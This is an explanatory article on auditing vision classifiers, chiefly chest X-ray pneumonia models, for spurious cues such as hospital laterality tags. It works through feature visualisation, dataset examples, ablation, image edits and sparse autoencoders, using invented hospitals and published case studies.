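# Feature visualisation, dataset examples and ablation as audits of vision models for spurious cues

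## Spurious cues in image classifiers and why test scores hide them

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label it covers, such as how likely a chest X-ray is to show pneumonia. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the rule that turns pixels into scores from labelled pictures. Sometimes they learn a bad rule that happens to work. For example, chest X-rays usually carry a laterality marker, a metal or printed tag that shows left or right, and its style often differs between hospitals. If one hospital also treats far more pneumonia than another, a network trained on X-rays from both can predict pneumonia fairly well from the marker, but then fail at a new hospital.

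Auditors can use three techniques to look for such faults inside the trained network. Feature visualisation synthesises an image that strongly excites a chosen part of the network. Dataset examples are the real images that excite that part most. Ablation means switching the part off and measuring how the predictions change.

### How training produces a rule

A greyscale picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, which pass through a stack of layers made up of units. In a convolutional network, long the usual design for image classifiers, a unit is a small filter that slides across the previous layer's output and computes a weighted sum at every position. This sum, after any negative value is set to zero, is the unit's activation, which is large where the filter's pattern is present and near zero where it is absent. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches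 of colour, and units in late layers to more complicated things. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a late unit that responds to aeroplanes in a network trained only on scene labels such as "airfield" and "hangar". A pattern can also correspond to a direction, which is a particular mix of activations across many units. The final layer combines the activations into a score p between 0 and 1.

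Training sets the weights in all those sums. The network scores a batch of labelled images, and a loss function measures how far each score is from the label. For a yes-or-no label the usual loss is

L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the label says pneumonia and 0 if it does not. An optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and the cycle repeats over many batches. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a network with 6,963,081 parameters. They trained it on 70 per cent of the patients from two hospital systems, used 10 per cent to decide when to stop, and kept 20 per cent back for the final test.

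Any property of the pixels that helps to predict y will lower the loss, even if it has no connection with disease. A spurious cue is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence for it, so the correlation may not hold in other data. Besides tags, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists scanner manufacturers and surgical markings on skin among the cues that earlier studies found. Relying on such a cue is called shortcut learning. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, also mention the name "Clever Hans behavior", after the horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner.

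### Two invented hospitals

This invented example uses exaggerated rates to keep the arithmetic short. Northside is a hospital that takes very sick patients, and 80 per cent of its chest X-rays show pneumonia. Its technicians mark X-rays with a round metal tag. Southside is an outpatient clinic where 10 per cent of chest X-rays show pneumonia, and its machines print a plain letter on them. A developer pools images from both, trains a network to detect pneumonia, and tests it on 2,000 new X-rays, 1,000 from each site.

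Suppose the network has learned to use only the tag. It returns 0.8 for a round tag and 0.1 for a printed letter, the best predictions possible from the tag alone. A network that returned the overall pneumonia rate of 0.45 for every patient would have an average loss of 0.69. Using the tag lowers the loss to 0.41 without any information from the lungs. The whole gain comes from the difference between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. If both rates had been 45 per cent, the tag would not have lowered the loss. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) also links shortcut learning to large differences in disease prevalence between the groups that a cue distinguishes.

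If the developer counts any score above 0.5 as a diagnosis of pneumonia, the results are these:

| Group | X-rays | Score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, round tag | 800 | 0.8 | 800 |
| No pneumonia, round tag | 200 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pneumonia, printed letter | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| No pneumonia, printed letter | 900 | 0.1 | 900 |

That makes 1,700 correct out of 2,000, or 85 per cent.

Medical studies more often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The test set holds 900 patients with pneumonia and 1,100 without, which gives 990,000 pairs. In 720,000 of them, the patient with pneumonia has the round tag and the other patient has the printed letter, so the model ranks the pair correctly.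 In another 250,000, both patients have the same marker and tie. The model ranks the remaining 20,000 incorrectly. The AUC is (720,000 + 125,000) / 990,000, or 0.85. Zech and colleagues got a similar AUC on real data, 0.861, by ranking X-rays only by the pneumonia rate of the hospital system they came from.

An internal test uses new images from the sites that supplied the training data. It can show whether the network has merely memorised its training images, but not whether it relies on the tag, because the new images carry the same link between tag and disease. A larger internal test set would carry it too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple example. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture. It did very well on new pictures built the same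 way, but no better than chance once the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separated stars from moons in the original pictures, so no score on such pictures could show which rule the network had learned.

An external test uses images from other sites. Let Eastside be a third invented hospital, where 200 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia and every X-ray bears the same square tag. The model gives every patient the same score, so all 160,000 pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without are tied, and the AUC is 0.5. Accuracy is a poor guide here because it depends on which familiar tag the square one resembles. If it resembles the round tag, the model diagnoses pneumonia in all 1,000 patients and is 20 per cent accurate. If it resembles the printed letter, the model diagnoses pneumonia in no one and is 80 per cent accurate, despite missing all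 200 cases.

The developer could have found the fault without Eastside by scoring each row of the table separately. The lowest of these scores is the worst-group accuracy, where cases are grouped by label and by presence of the cue. It is zero here, but real models usually fail less completely. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds, mostly matching each bird to its natural background. A standard network reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average and 60.0 per cent in its worst group.

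To measure worst-group accuracy, someone must first suspect the tag and then record which tag each image has. Those records can be wrong. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) checked five X-rays by eye and found chest drains in three that had been automatically labelled "no drain".

External tests can also miss a spurious cue that accompanies the diagnosis at hospitals everywhere, such as a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier pneumothorax classifier with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. A model that relies on drains may pass tests at many new hospitals, as Zech and colleagues warned, and still be of little use in an emergency department, where the patient who needs the diagnosis has no drain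 yet. When an external score does fall, the drop alone does not identify the cue.

### Encoding a cue and relying on it

A model encodes a cue if the cue can be read from its activations, and relies on the cue if its predictions change when the cue changes. Many sound models encode the tag without relying on it, so finding a trace of the tag in the network does not show that the model is faulty. To measure encoding, researchers usually freeze the network and train a small second classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from the activations. To measure reliance, they have to intervene, either by ablating part of the network or by editing the image, for example by painting out the tag.

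In the invented hospital example, even a perfect pneumonia detector that ignored the tags would encode the hospital. A probe could guess "Northside" whenever the activations indicated pneumonia and "Southside" otherwise, and it would be right for 800 + 900 of the 2,000 test X-rays, or 85 per cent. If both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate in the test set, the same probe on the same model would be right only 50 per cent of the time. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, make both points about patients' sex and race: features of the disease can be used to predict the group simply because they correlate with it, and a probe's accuracy depends on the evaluation data as well as on the model.

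There is also good experimental evidence for this distinction. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained many versions of a network to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs), varying the amount of age information in its activations. They then compared versions from which a probe could predict a patient's age equally well, to within about nine years. Where the training data had no age gap between sick and healthy patients, performance differed by an average of 1.6 per cent per decade of life. Where the gap was 11 years, it differed by 47 per cent. Age was encoded equally strongly in both cases, so an auditor could not have identified the unfair models from the strength of the encoding.

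A network that has learned to recognise disease can still rely on a spurious cue. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) stamped small symbols on training X-rays so that the symbols usually matched the diagnoses. On clean X-rays from another hospital's collection, the network trained on these images had an average AUC of 0.872, about the same as the 0.866 of a network that had never seen the symbols. Its AUC rose to 1.000 when they stamped the matching symbol on the sick patients' X-rays, and fell to 0.001 when they stamped it on the healthy patients' X-rays instead. Whenever the symbol appeared, it overrode the network's ability to recognise disease, and an external test on unstamped images would not have revealed this.

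### What a heatmap leaves out

The most familiar way to explain a classifier is a heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, which colours the regions of an image that contributed to one prediction. For the tag-reading network, a heatmap of a Northside X-ray would highlight the corner with the tag, and anyone who saw it would rightly be suspicious.

But the map shows only a location. The network might be responding to the round outline, the brightness of the metal, or any object in that corner, and it would fail at a different set of hospitals in each case. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) discusses a photograph of a woodpecker whose heatmap highlights the eye and a red stripe on the head. The heatmap does not show whether colour or shape determined the classification.

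Some cues, such as contrast and image quality, are properties of the whole image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that saliency maps do not usually highlight these cues and may even draw viewers' attention away from them. If Northside's scanner produced slightly grainier images, a network that relied on the grain could yield a heatmap spread over the lungs, which would look reassuring.

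A heatmap also describes only one prediction on one image. To find out whether the network treats other X-rays the same way, a reader has to go through many maps and guess what they have in common. The maps also do not identify the part of the network responsible, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, regard this as the main obstacle to repair.

Auditors can examine individual units to look for spurious cues. A unit applies the same computation to every image, so the images that activate it most strongly are evidence about the network in general. If those images all show round metal tags but vary in patient size and in how clear the lungs are, the unit probably encodes the tag. An auditor can then switch the unit off to test whether the network relies on it.

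### What an audit needs

An auditor needs the model's weights to record activations or switch off units. A hospital that buys a classifier as a service and receives only scores can still run external tests and edit images, but it cannot inspect the model's units.

The auditor also needs a set of images, and its make-up matters as much as its size, because dataset examples can only come from that set. In a set from Northside alone, every X-ray has the round tag. A unit that detects the tag would respond to all of them, so its top images would look like an ordinary sample of patients.

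Finally, someone has to tell medical signs from artefacts, which takes knowledge of the disease and of how hospitals make and store images. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images by hand to discover that one hospital's emergency department stored its X-rays with light and dark reversed, while its wards did not. Some of this work may pass to AI. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes instructions for an AI rater that views the X-rays that activate a given feature and scores the feature from 0, clear evidence of pneumothorax, to 10, clearly spurious. The instructions list the artefacts to watch for, including drains, electrodes, pacemakers, image borders and burned-in text, so much of the expert knowledge was supplied to the rater in advance.

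## How the three tools work and combine into an audit

An auditor first uses synthetic images and dataset examples to guess what a unit responds to, then tests the guess with ablation and image edits.

### Synthesising an image for a unit

During training, the images stay fixed and the optimiser changes the weights. In feature visualisation, the weights stay fixed and the optimiser changes the image. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write the goal as

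x* = argmax over x of [aᵢ(x) − R(x)]

where x is an image, aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on that image, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. "Argmax" means the image for which the bracket is largest.

No computer can try every image, so the search starts from random noise and improves it step by step. At each step the computer runs the image through the network and works out the gradient, which is how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then brightens or darkens every pixel in proportion. Yosinski and colleagues follow each step with a small clean-up operation r, such as a slight blur, which does the job of the penalty:

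x ← r(x + η · ∂aᵢ/∂x)

Here η is the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used 2,560 steps per image in *Feature Visualization*. The target can be a unit at one position, a whole channel, a direction, or the final score for a class.

Without a penalty, the image is usually useless because it fills with fine static that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in particular. This static is high-frequency, meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Researchers can only partly explain it. Olah and colleagues point to the layers that shrink the picture by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones. When the computer traces the gradient back through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern.

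Yosinski and colleagues suggest another cause, which they call a tentative hypothesis. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five filters for the broadest edge patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest had 5.4. A later unit that uses both needs larger weights on the fine filters. A small change in fine detail then changes the unit's activation more than an equal change in a broad shape, so the gradient favours fine detail.

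The static is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, often invisible changes that make a network misclassify them. So it reveals something true about the network. But no hospital produces X-rays that look like this, and an auditor looking for tags needs a picture closer to a real X-ray.

### Getting rid of the static

The most direct remedy is to penalise high frequencies. A total-variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect. *VITAL* (2025) still includes a total-variation term. But real edges are high-frequency too, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that these penalties suppress them along with the noise. A strong blur would remove details such as the thin outline of a metal tag.

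The settings therefore change the picture a good deal. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of four clean-up operations and kept four, which gave visibly different pictures for the same "gorilla" output. They recommend looking at all four. A gentler option is to filter the gradient instead of the image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of image generators, divides each frequency component of the gradient by its frequency. Fine detail then builds up slowly, but it can still appear if the gradient keeps adding it.

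Random jitter instead shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step. Static that depends on an exact alignment of pixels loses its effect when the image moves, but a ring or an eye stays recognisable. Olah and colleagues found that even small movements helped a lot. They shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

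Any picture is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and a Fourier parametrisation lets the optimiser adjust the list of waves z instead of the pixels. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes this as x = F⁻¹(z), where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture. Olah and colleagues also rescale the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. The best images are the same as before, but the search takes a different path and tends to end at one with less static. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) fixes the strength of every wave, so that the optimiser can only change where its crests fall. This produced readable images for large modern networks, on which the earlier tricks had worked poorly.

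A generative prior is the strongest constraint. A second network, already trained to produce realistic pictures, draws the image, and the optimiser can change only that network's inputs. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion for this in *DiG-IN*. They produced pictures that look like photographs, and could tell apart four units that each responded to a different kind of water. But Olah and colleagues note that a viewer may not know which parts of such a picture come from the unit and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained on X-rays from Northside and Southside would have learned that round tags tend to accompany diseased lungs, so it might draw diseased lungs for a unit that responds only to the tag.

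*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that networks trained to withstand adversarial examples give recognisable images by plain gradient ascent, without a penalty, while standard networks do not. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, chose such networks for their main illustrations because the images from standard ones are often hard to parse. The finding is of limited use to an auditor, who has to examine the network that the hospital will run. Retraining that network for robustness would produce a different one, perhaps with different faults.

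Even a clean image may show only one of the things that excite a unit. For one unit in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on photographs, Olah and colleagues first got an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then synthesised several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one curved upwards, so the common element seemed to be fur. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

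### Ranking real images

To find dataset examples, the auditor runs every image in a collection through the network, records the unit's activation on each, and sorts the images by activation. This requires no gradients or penalty tuning. It helps to mark where in each image the activation was highest. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with a layer that divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, and saved the 50 patches with the highest activations, along with their source photographs.

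The top-ranked images can show too narrow a range of what a channel responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose top nine images were all dog faces, but which also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Another channel had only human faces in its top nine but also responded to a cat and to lions. An auditor should sample lower ranks as well, for example ten images from each tenth of the activation range. Low-ranked images can also disprove a guess about what a unit detects, for example if many X-rays with a round tag barely activate the supposed tag unit.

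A worse problem is that sampling more images from the same collection can't separate two properties that always occur together. Suppose again that Northside's scanner produces slightly grainy pictures, so that every X-ray with a round tag also has grain. The top 50 images for a tag unit would all have both properties, and so would the top 50 for a grain unit. Wong and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked people to name the pattern behind a feature, because images from a single class have many things in common and not all of them activate the feature. They therefore showed images from two classes that both activated it, which left fewer shared patterns to choose from. The equivalent here would be to find Northside X-rays on which someone forgot the tag.

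If there are none, a synthetic image may help. It starts from noise, in which tag and grain have no connection, and the optimiser adds only what raises the activation. An image full of bright rings on a smooth background would suggest that the tag causes the activation. Olah and colleagues' main reason for optimising images is that it can separate the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them.

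However, the argument is weaker for some cues. Rings in the synthetic image are evidence for the tag. Grain is a high-frequency pattern, so the measures that remove static would also remove grain, and its absence is hardly evidence against it. Researchers also dispute more generally how far synthetic images can be trusted.

Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a scale from optimisation without any penalty to searching through real images. Methods closer to the real-image end produce more realistic pictures but also bring back the correlations in the data. An auditor who views both optimised and real images has some protection against the weaknesses of each.

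Augustin and colleagues also started from a real photograph and used the generator to raise or lower one unit's activation while keeping the main object almost unchanged. For a unit that other researchers had labelled spurious for the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand to the picture and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically, although the crab itself hardly changed. The method therefore describes the unit and, by measuring the change in confidence, begins to test whether the classifier relies on it.

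### Switching a unit off

To ablate a unit, the auditor replaces its activation a(x) with some other value and lets the later layers run as usual. There are several choices for the replacement:

| Ablation | Replacement for a(x) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero means that the pattern is absent |
| Mean | The average of a(x′) over a reference set of images x′ | The later layers treat an average value as neutral |
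| Resampling | a(x′) for a randomly drawn x′, repeated, with the effects averaged | A value from another image fits with the rest of this one |

When ablating a unit in a convolutional network, zero is often a reasonable replacement value if the unit outputs zero when its pattern is missing. In other networks, zero may be arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the components of language models. The same concern applies to vision transformers, a newer design that represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers, which can be positive or negative.

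The choice of reference set matters for mean ablation and resampling because both delete only the information that varies across that set (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). If the auditor averaged the tag unit's activation over Northside's X-rays alone, the replacement would be the value for "round tag present", and ablating the unit would change almost nothing at Northside.

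The choice of replacement value can change the result substantially. Suppose a tag unit has an activation of 2.0 on X-rays with a round tag and 0 on the others, and the reference set contains equal numbers of each. A healthy Southside patient, whose X-ray has no round tag, has a score of 0.08. Zero ablation leaves this score unchanged because the activation is already zero. Mean ablation sets the activation to 1.0, which never occurs on a real X-ray. If each unit of activation adds 1.2 to the log-odds of pneumonia, ln(p / (1 − p)), the score rises to 0.23. Resampling gives this patient a round tag's activation half the time, and the average score is 0.29. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled choice because every replacement is an activation that really occurs, but resampling still inserts a tag that is not there.

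*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about the image that the unit passed to later layers. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the image look like a different one to those layers, or can clash with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. Later layers never learned to handle such combinations, so the output can change even if the unit's information was unimportant.

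Li and Janson reduce spoofing by searching for the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least, which they call optimal ablation. On a task for the small language model GPT-2, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods was therefore spoofing. The proportions may differ in an image classifier, but an auditor should be wary of an effect that appears under only one form of ablation.

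A cue may also lie along a direction instead of in one unit. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, remove it by projection:

a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here a is the list of activations in a layer, v is the cue's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average list of activations for images without the cue. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The formula replaces the amount of a that lies along v with the amount typical of images without the cue. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (5, 5), then a has 3 + 4 = 7 units along v. If images without the cue typically have 1 unit along v, the formula subtracts 6 units along v and gives a′ = (1.4, 0.2).

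Anders and colleagues find v by training a linear probe to detect the cue and using its weights, so someone must already have labelled the cue. They explicitly make the strong assumption that everything else the network encodes lies at right angles to v. This assumption could easily fail for the two hospitals, where a probe for the tag can partly rely on signs of pneumonia. Projecting out the probe's direction would then also remove some evidence of disease. Training the probe on equal numbers of sick patients with and without the tag would reduce this risk.

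A null result is also ambiguous, because other units may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

### Editing the picture

An image edit, such as painting out the tag, avoids most of these difficulties. It affects every route by which the tag could influence the diagnosis, so the auditor does not need to know which units are involved. Ablation still helps to locate the fault inside the network, which matters if the developer hopes to repair it.

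Edits can also add a suspected cue instead of removing it. Wong and colleagues added a chain-link fence to photographs of other things, and their classifier, whose final layer they had simplified, labelled them "ballplayer". Adding water produced the label "snorkel". Participants had already identified both patterns as spurious from dataset examples, so the edits were a fair test of their guess.

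An edit can introduce a new cue. For example, if the auditor paints a black square over a tag, the network may react to the square. To avoid creating sharp edges, Sharma blurred patches of the aircraft photographs instead of filling them with a flat colour, and blurred a random patch of the same photograph for comparison. Only the difference between the effects of the two blurs is attributed to the chosen region. Some cues are also much harder to remove than others. A tag in the corner of an X-ray is easy to paint out, but a chest drain lies across the lung, so the auditor has to invent the tissue behind it.

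### Units that respond to several things

Feature visualisation and ablation are easiest to interpret when a unit responds to one pattern, but many units respond to several. Researchers call these units polysemantic. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies.

The usual explanation is that a network has more patterns to represent than units, so it represents them as directions across several units. Two units can represent three patterns if the first pattern excites only one unit, the second excites only the other, and the third excites both. Later layers can usually tell the patterns apart as long as they rarely occur together, but each unit responds to two unrelated patterns. If a unit responds to both a tag and dense patches in the lung, ablating it removes both signals, and the auditor cannot tell which one the diagnosis depended on.

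A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe it with two equations:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first turns the activations a into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second rebuilds an approximation â of the original activations. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

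‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ|fₖ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises each active feature, so most features stay at zero for any one image. Sharma used this method to expand 768 channels into 8,192 features, and the reconstruction preserved 99.78 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Each feature k has its own direction dₖ, a column of W_dec, and the auditor can treat it like a unit. Its dataset examples are the images with the highest fₖ, and the optimiser can synthesise an image that raises it. To ablate it, one subtracts its contribution:

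a′ = a − fₖdₖ

Stevens and colleagues get the same result by reconstructing the activations, recording the reconstruction error, changing the feature, reconstructing again, adding the error back, and comparing the outputs. Adding the error back prevents the imperfect reconstruction from itself altering the prediction. Sharma did not make this correction, and so needed a baseline run in which the autoencoder reconstructed the activations with no feature removed.

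In one example from Stevens and colleagues, a classifier labelled a photograph "blue jay". They selected the bird's wing and found a feature whose most strongly activating images showed blue feathers. When they suppressed that feature, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This is what one would expect if the feature represented blue feathers, though it is a single hand-picked case.

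The features are cleaner candidates than raw units but far from perfect. One of Sharma's features responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the area around the engines, but only on Boeing 737s. It is hard to say whether such a feature stands for a part, a type of aircraft, or a mixture of the two.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the random starting point of its training. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same layer of an image model and paired their most similar features. Li counted a pair as equivalent if ablating the second feature changed the model's output as ablating the first did, to within half the size of the first change. Depending on the setting, 12 to 70 per cent of pairs passed. An auditor who finds a "tag feature" in one autoencoder should therefore check whether a second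 autoencoder leads to the same conclusion.

Auditors will probably want help naming thousands of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI images and had an AI model describe features from their top images. A separate run of the same AI model then picked the right description out of five for 83 of 100 features from one image model and 70 of 100 from another, compared with 20 expected by chance. These were the 100 features that scored best for responding to a single anatomical concept, and the data excluded pathological cases. The result is therefore encouraging for anatomy, but it doesn't show how well the method would distinguish disease from artefacts.

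### An audit of the two-hospital network

This example again uses Northside, with its round metal tags, and Southside, with its printed letters. The network in the first example used only the tag. Here the developer has trained a more realistic one, which uses both the lungs and the tag. All the numbers below are invented.

The auditor collects 800 new X-rays, 200 for each combination of diagnosis and marker, and uses half of each group to find suspects and the other half to test them. Without this split, the auditor could find a pattern that stood out only by chance and then test it on the same images.

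**Choosing units.** The last layer has 512 units and computes the log-odds of pneumonia as

s = b + Σ wⱼaⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight on unit j and b is a constant. The score is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The auditor ranks the units by weight multiplied by typical activation, since a unit with a large weight matters little if it is hardly ever active, and starts with the top 30.

This shortlist can miss many of the units that a classifier relies on. Wong and colleagues tested a standard classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 2,048 units in its last layer. Its accuracy was 74.03 per cent with all units, 58.46 per cent with only the ten highest-weighted units for each class, and 55.22 per cent without those ten. They then refitted the last layer so that each class used only a few units. Accuracy fell slightly, to 72.24 per cent, but the top ten alone now reached 69.78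 per cent and the rest only 10.84 per cent. A shortlist from the refitted layer is much more complete, but it describes a slightly different model, so the auditor should repeat any test on the original.

**Viewing the images.** Unit 212 stands out because its top 50 X-rays all have round tags, while the patients differ in size and in the state of their lungs. Lower down the list, a few Southside X-rays with round electrodes on the chest activate the unit weakly. The synthetic image shows bright rings on plain grey, with no ribs or lungs. Before testing, the auditor writes down the guess that unit 212 responds to round metal tags and that the network relies on them.

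**Ablating the unit.** The auditor sets unit 212 to zero, its normal value on X-rays without a round object. The table shows the median scores on the 400 test images and the results of the edit described below.

| Group of 100 X-rays | Original | Unit 212 at zero | Round tag painted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, round tag | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| No pneumonia, round tag | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
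| Pneumonia, printed letter | 0.40 | 0.40 | Not applicable |
| No pneumonia, printed letter | 0.08 | 0.08 | Not applicable |

The ablation lowers the log-odds by 2.4 in both round-tag groups and leaves the other two groups unchanged. The drop is informative because it occurs only on tagged images. A drop alone would not be very informative, because the last layer only adds up contributions, so removing any unit with a large positive contribution lowers the score.

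The auditor therefore subtracts the drop on X-rays with a printed letter from the drop on X-rays with a round tag, separately for patients with and without pneumonia. For unit 212, this contrast is 2.4 in both groups. For 100 randomly chosen units with contributions of similar size, it is between −0.3 and 0.4.

The auditor needs to compare patients separately for each diagnosis. For example, a sound unit might respond to pneumonia in the lungs and add 1.1 to the log-odds of every patient who has it. Its contrast would be zero among patients with the same diagnosis. But 80 per cent of Northside's patients have pneumonia, compared with only 10 per cent of Southside's. In an ordinary mix of patients, ablating the unit would therefore lower the log-odds by an average of 0.88 at Northside and 0.11 at Southside. The contrast of 0.77 would be well above that of any random unit, and the auditor would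 wrongly conclude that the unit responds to a spurious cue.

The auditor paints over the round tags with the surrounding grey. The log-odds fall by 3.0 in both groups, and the scores now match those of Southside patients with the same diagnosis. Painting over an equally large patch of empty background changes the log-odds by less than 0.1. Unit 212 therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 3.0, or 80 per cent of the tag's effect, and the rest must pass through other units.

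**Deciding.** The auditor should fix the rule before seeing the test results. A reasonable one would be this:

- The network relies on the tag if painting it out changes the log-odds by at least 0.5 more than painting over the background does, in patients with pneumonia and in patients without. A change of 0.5 would move a score of 0.50 to 0.62 or 0.38.
- Unit 212 carries that reliance if its contrast is also larger than those of at least 99 of the 100 random units, for both diagnoses.

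Both conditions hold here, so the network should not go into use as it is. If only the edit had produced an effect, the network would still rely on the tag, but through units the auditor had not identified, and it still should not go into use. If only the ablation had produced an effect, the guess about the unit would probably be wrong. The unit might respond to Northside's grain, for instance, and the auditor would have to propose another cue and test it. If neither had produced an effect, the audit would have ruled out only reliance on this tag.

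The auditor can find where the network is likely to fail by pasting different objects onto Southside X-rays. A round tag raises the log-odds by 3.0 in either corner, a plain bright ring raises them by 2.7, and a bright square raises them by only 0.2. So the cue is a bright, round outline, whichever corner it is in. Eastside, the third hospital, uses square tags. A typical pneumonia patient there would score about 0.45, so the network would miss the pneumonia at a cut-off of 0.5, although the same lungs would score 0.93 at Northside.

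## Chest X-ray models that read the hospital: the case reports

The invented network that relied on Northside's tags closely resembles a real case. Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of providers in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images.

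Part of this gap is real. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. But part of it probably comes from the labelling, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

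### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. These are the AUCs for pneumonia on new patients:

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

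The joint network's score of 0.931 on its internal test is the odd result, although summaries usually focus on the fall to 0.815 in Indiana. The network was trained on data from Mount Sinai and NIH, and it scored far lower on each site's half of the internal test set than on the two combined. Its score in Indiana was no worse than its score at either site.

This is because in about three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled AUC, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the patient without it comes from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, which gave the AUC of 0.861 mentioned earlier, gets all these pairs right. (Zech and colleagues added this hospital-only comparison only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis.) To reach a pooled AUC of 0.931, the joint network must have ranked at least 97 per cent of these pairs correctly, although it ranked only 80.5 per cent of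 the pairs within Mount Sinai correctly.

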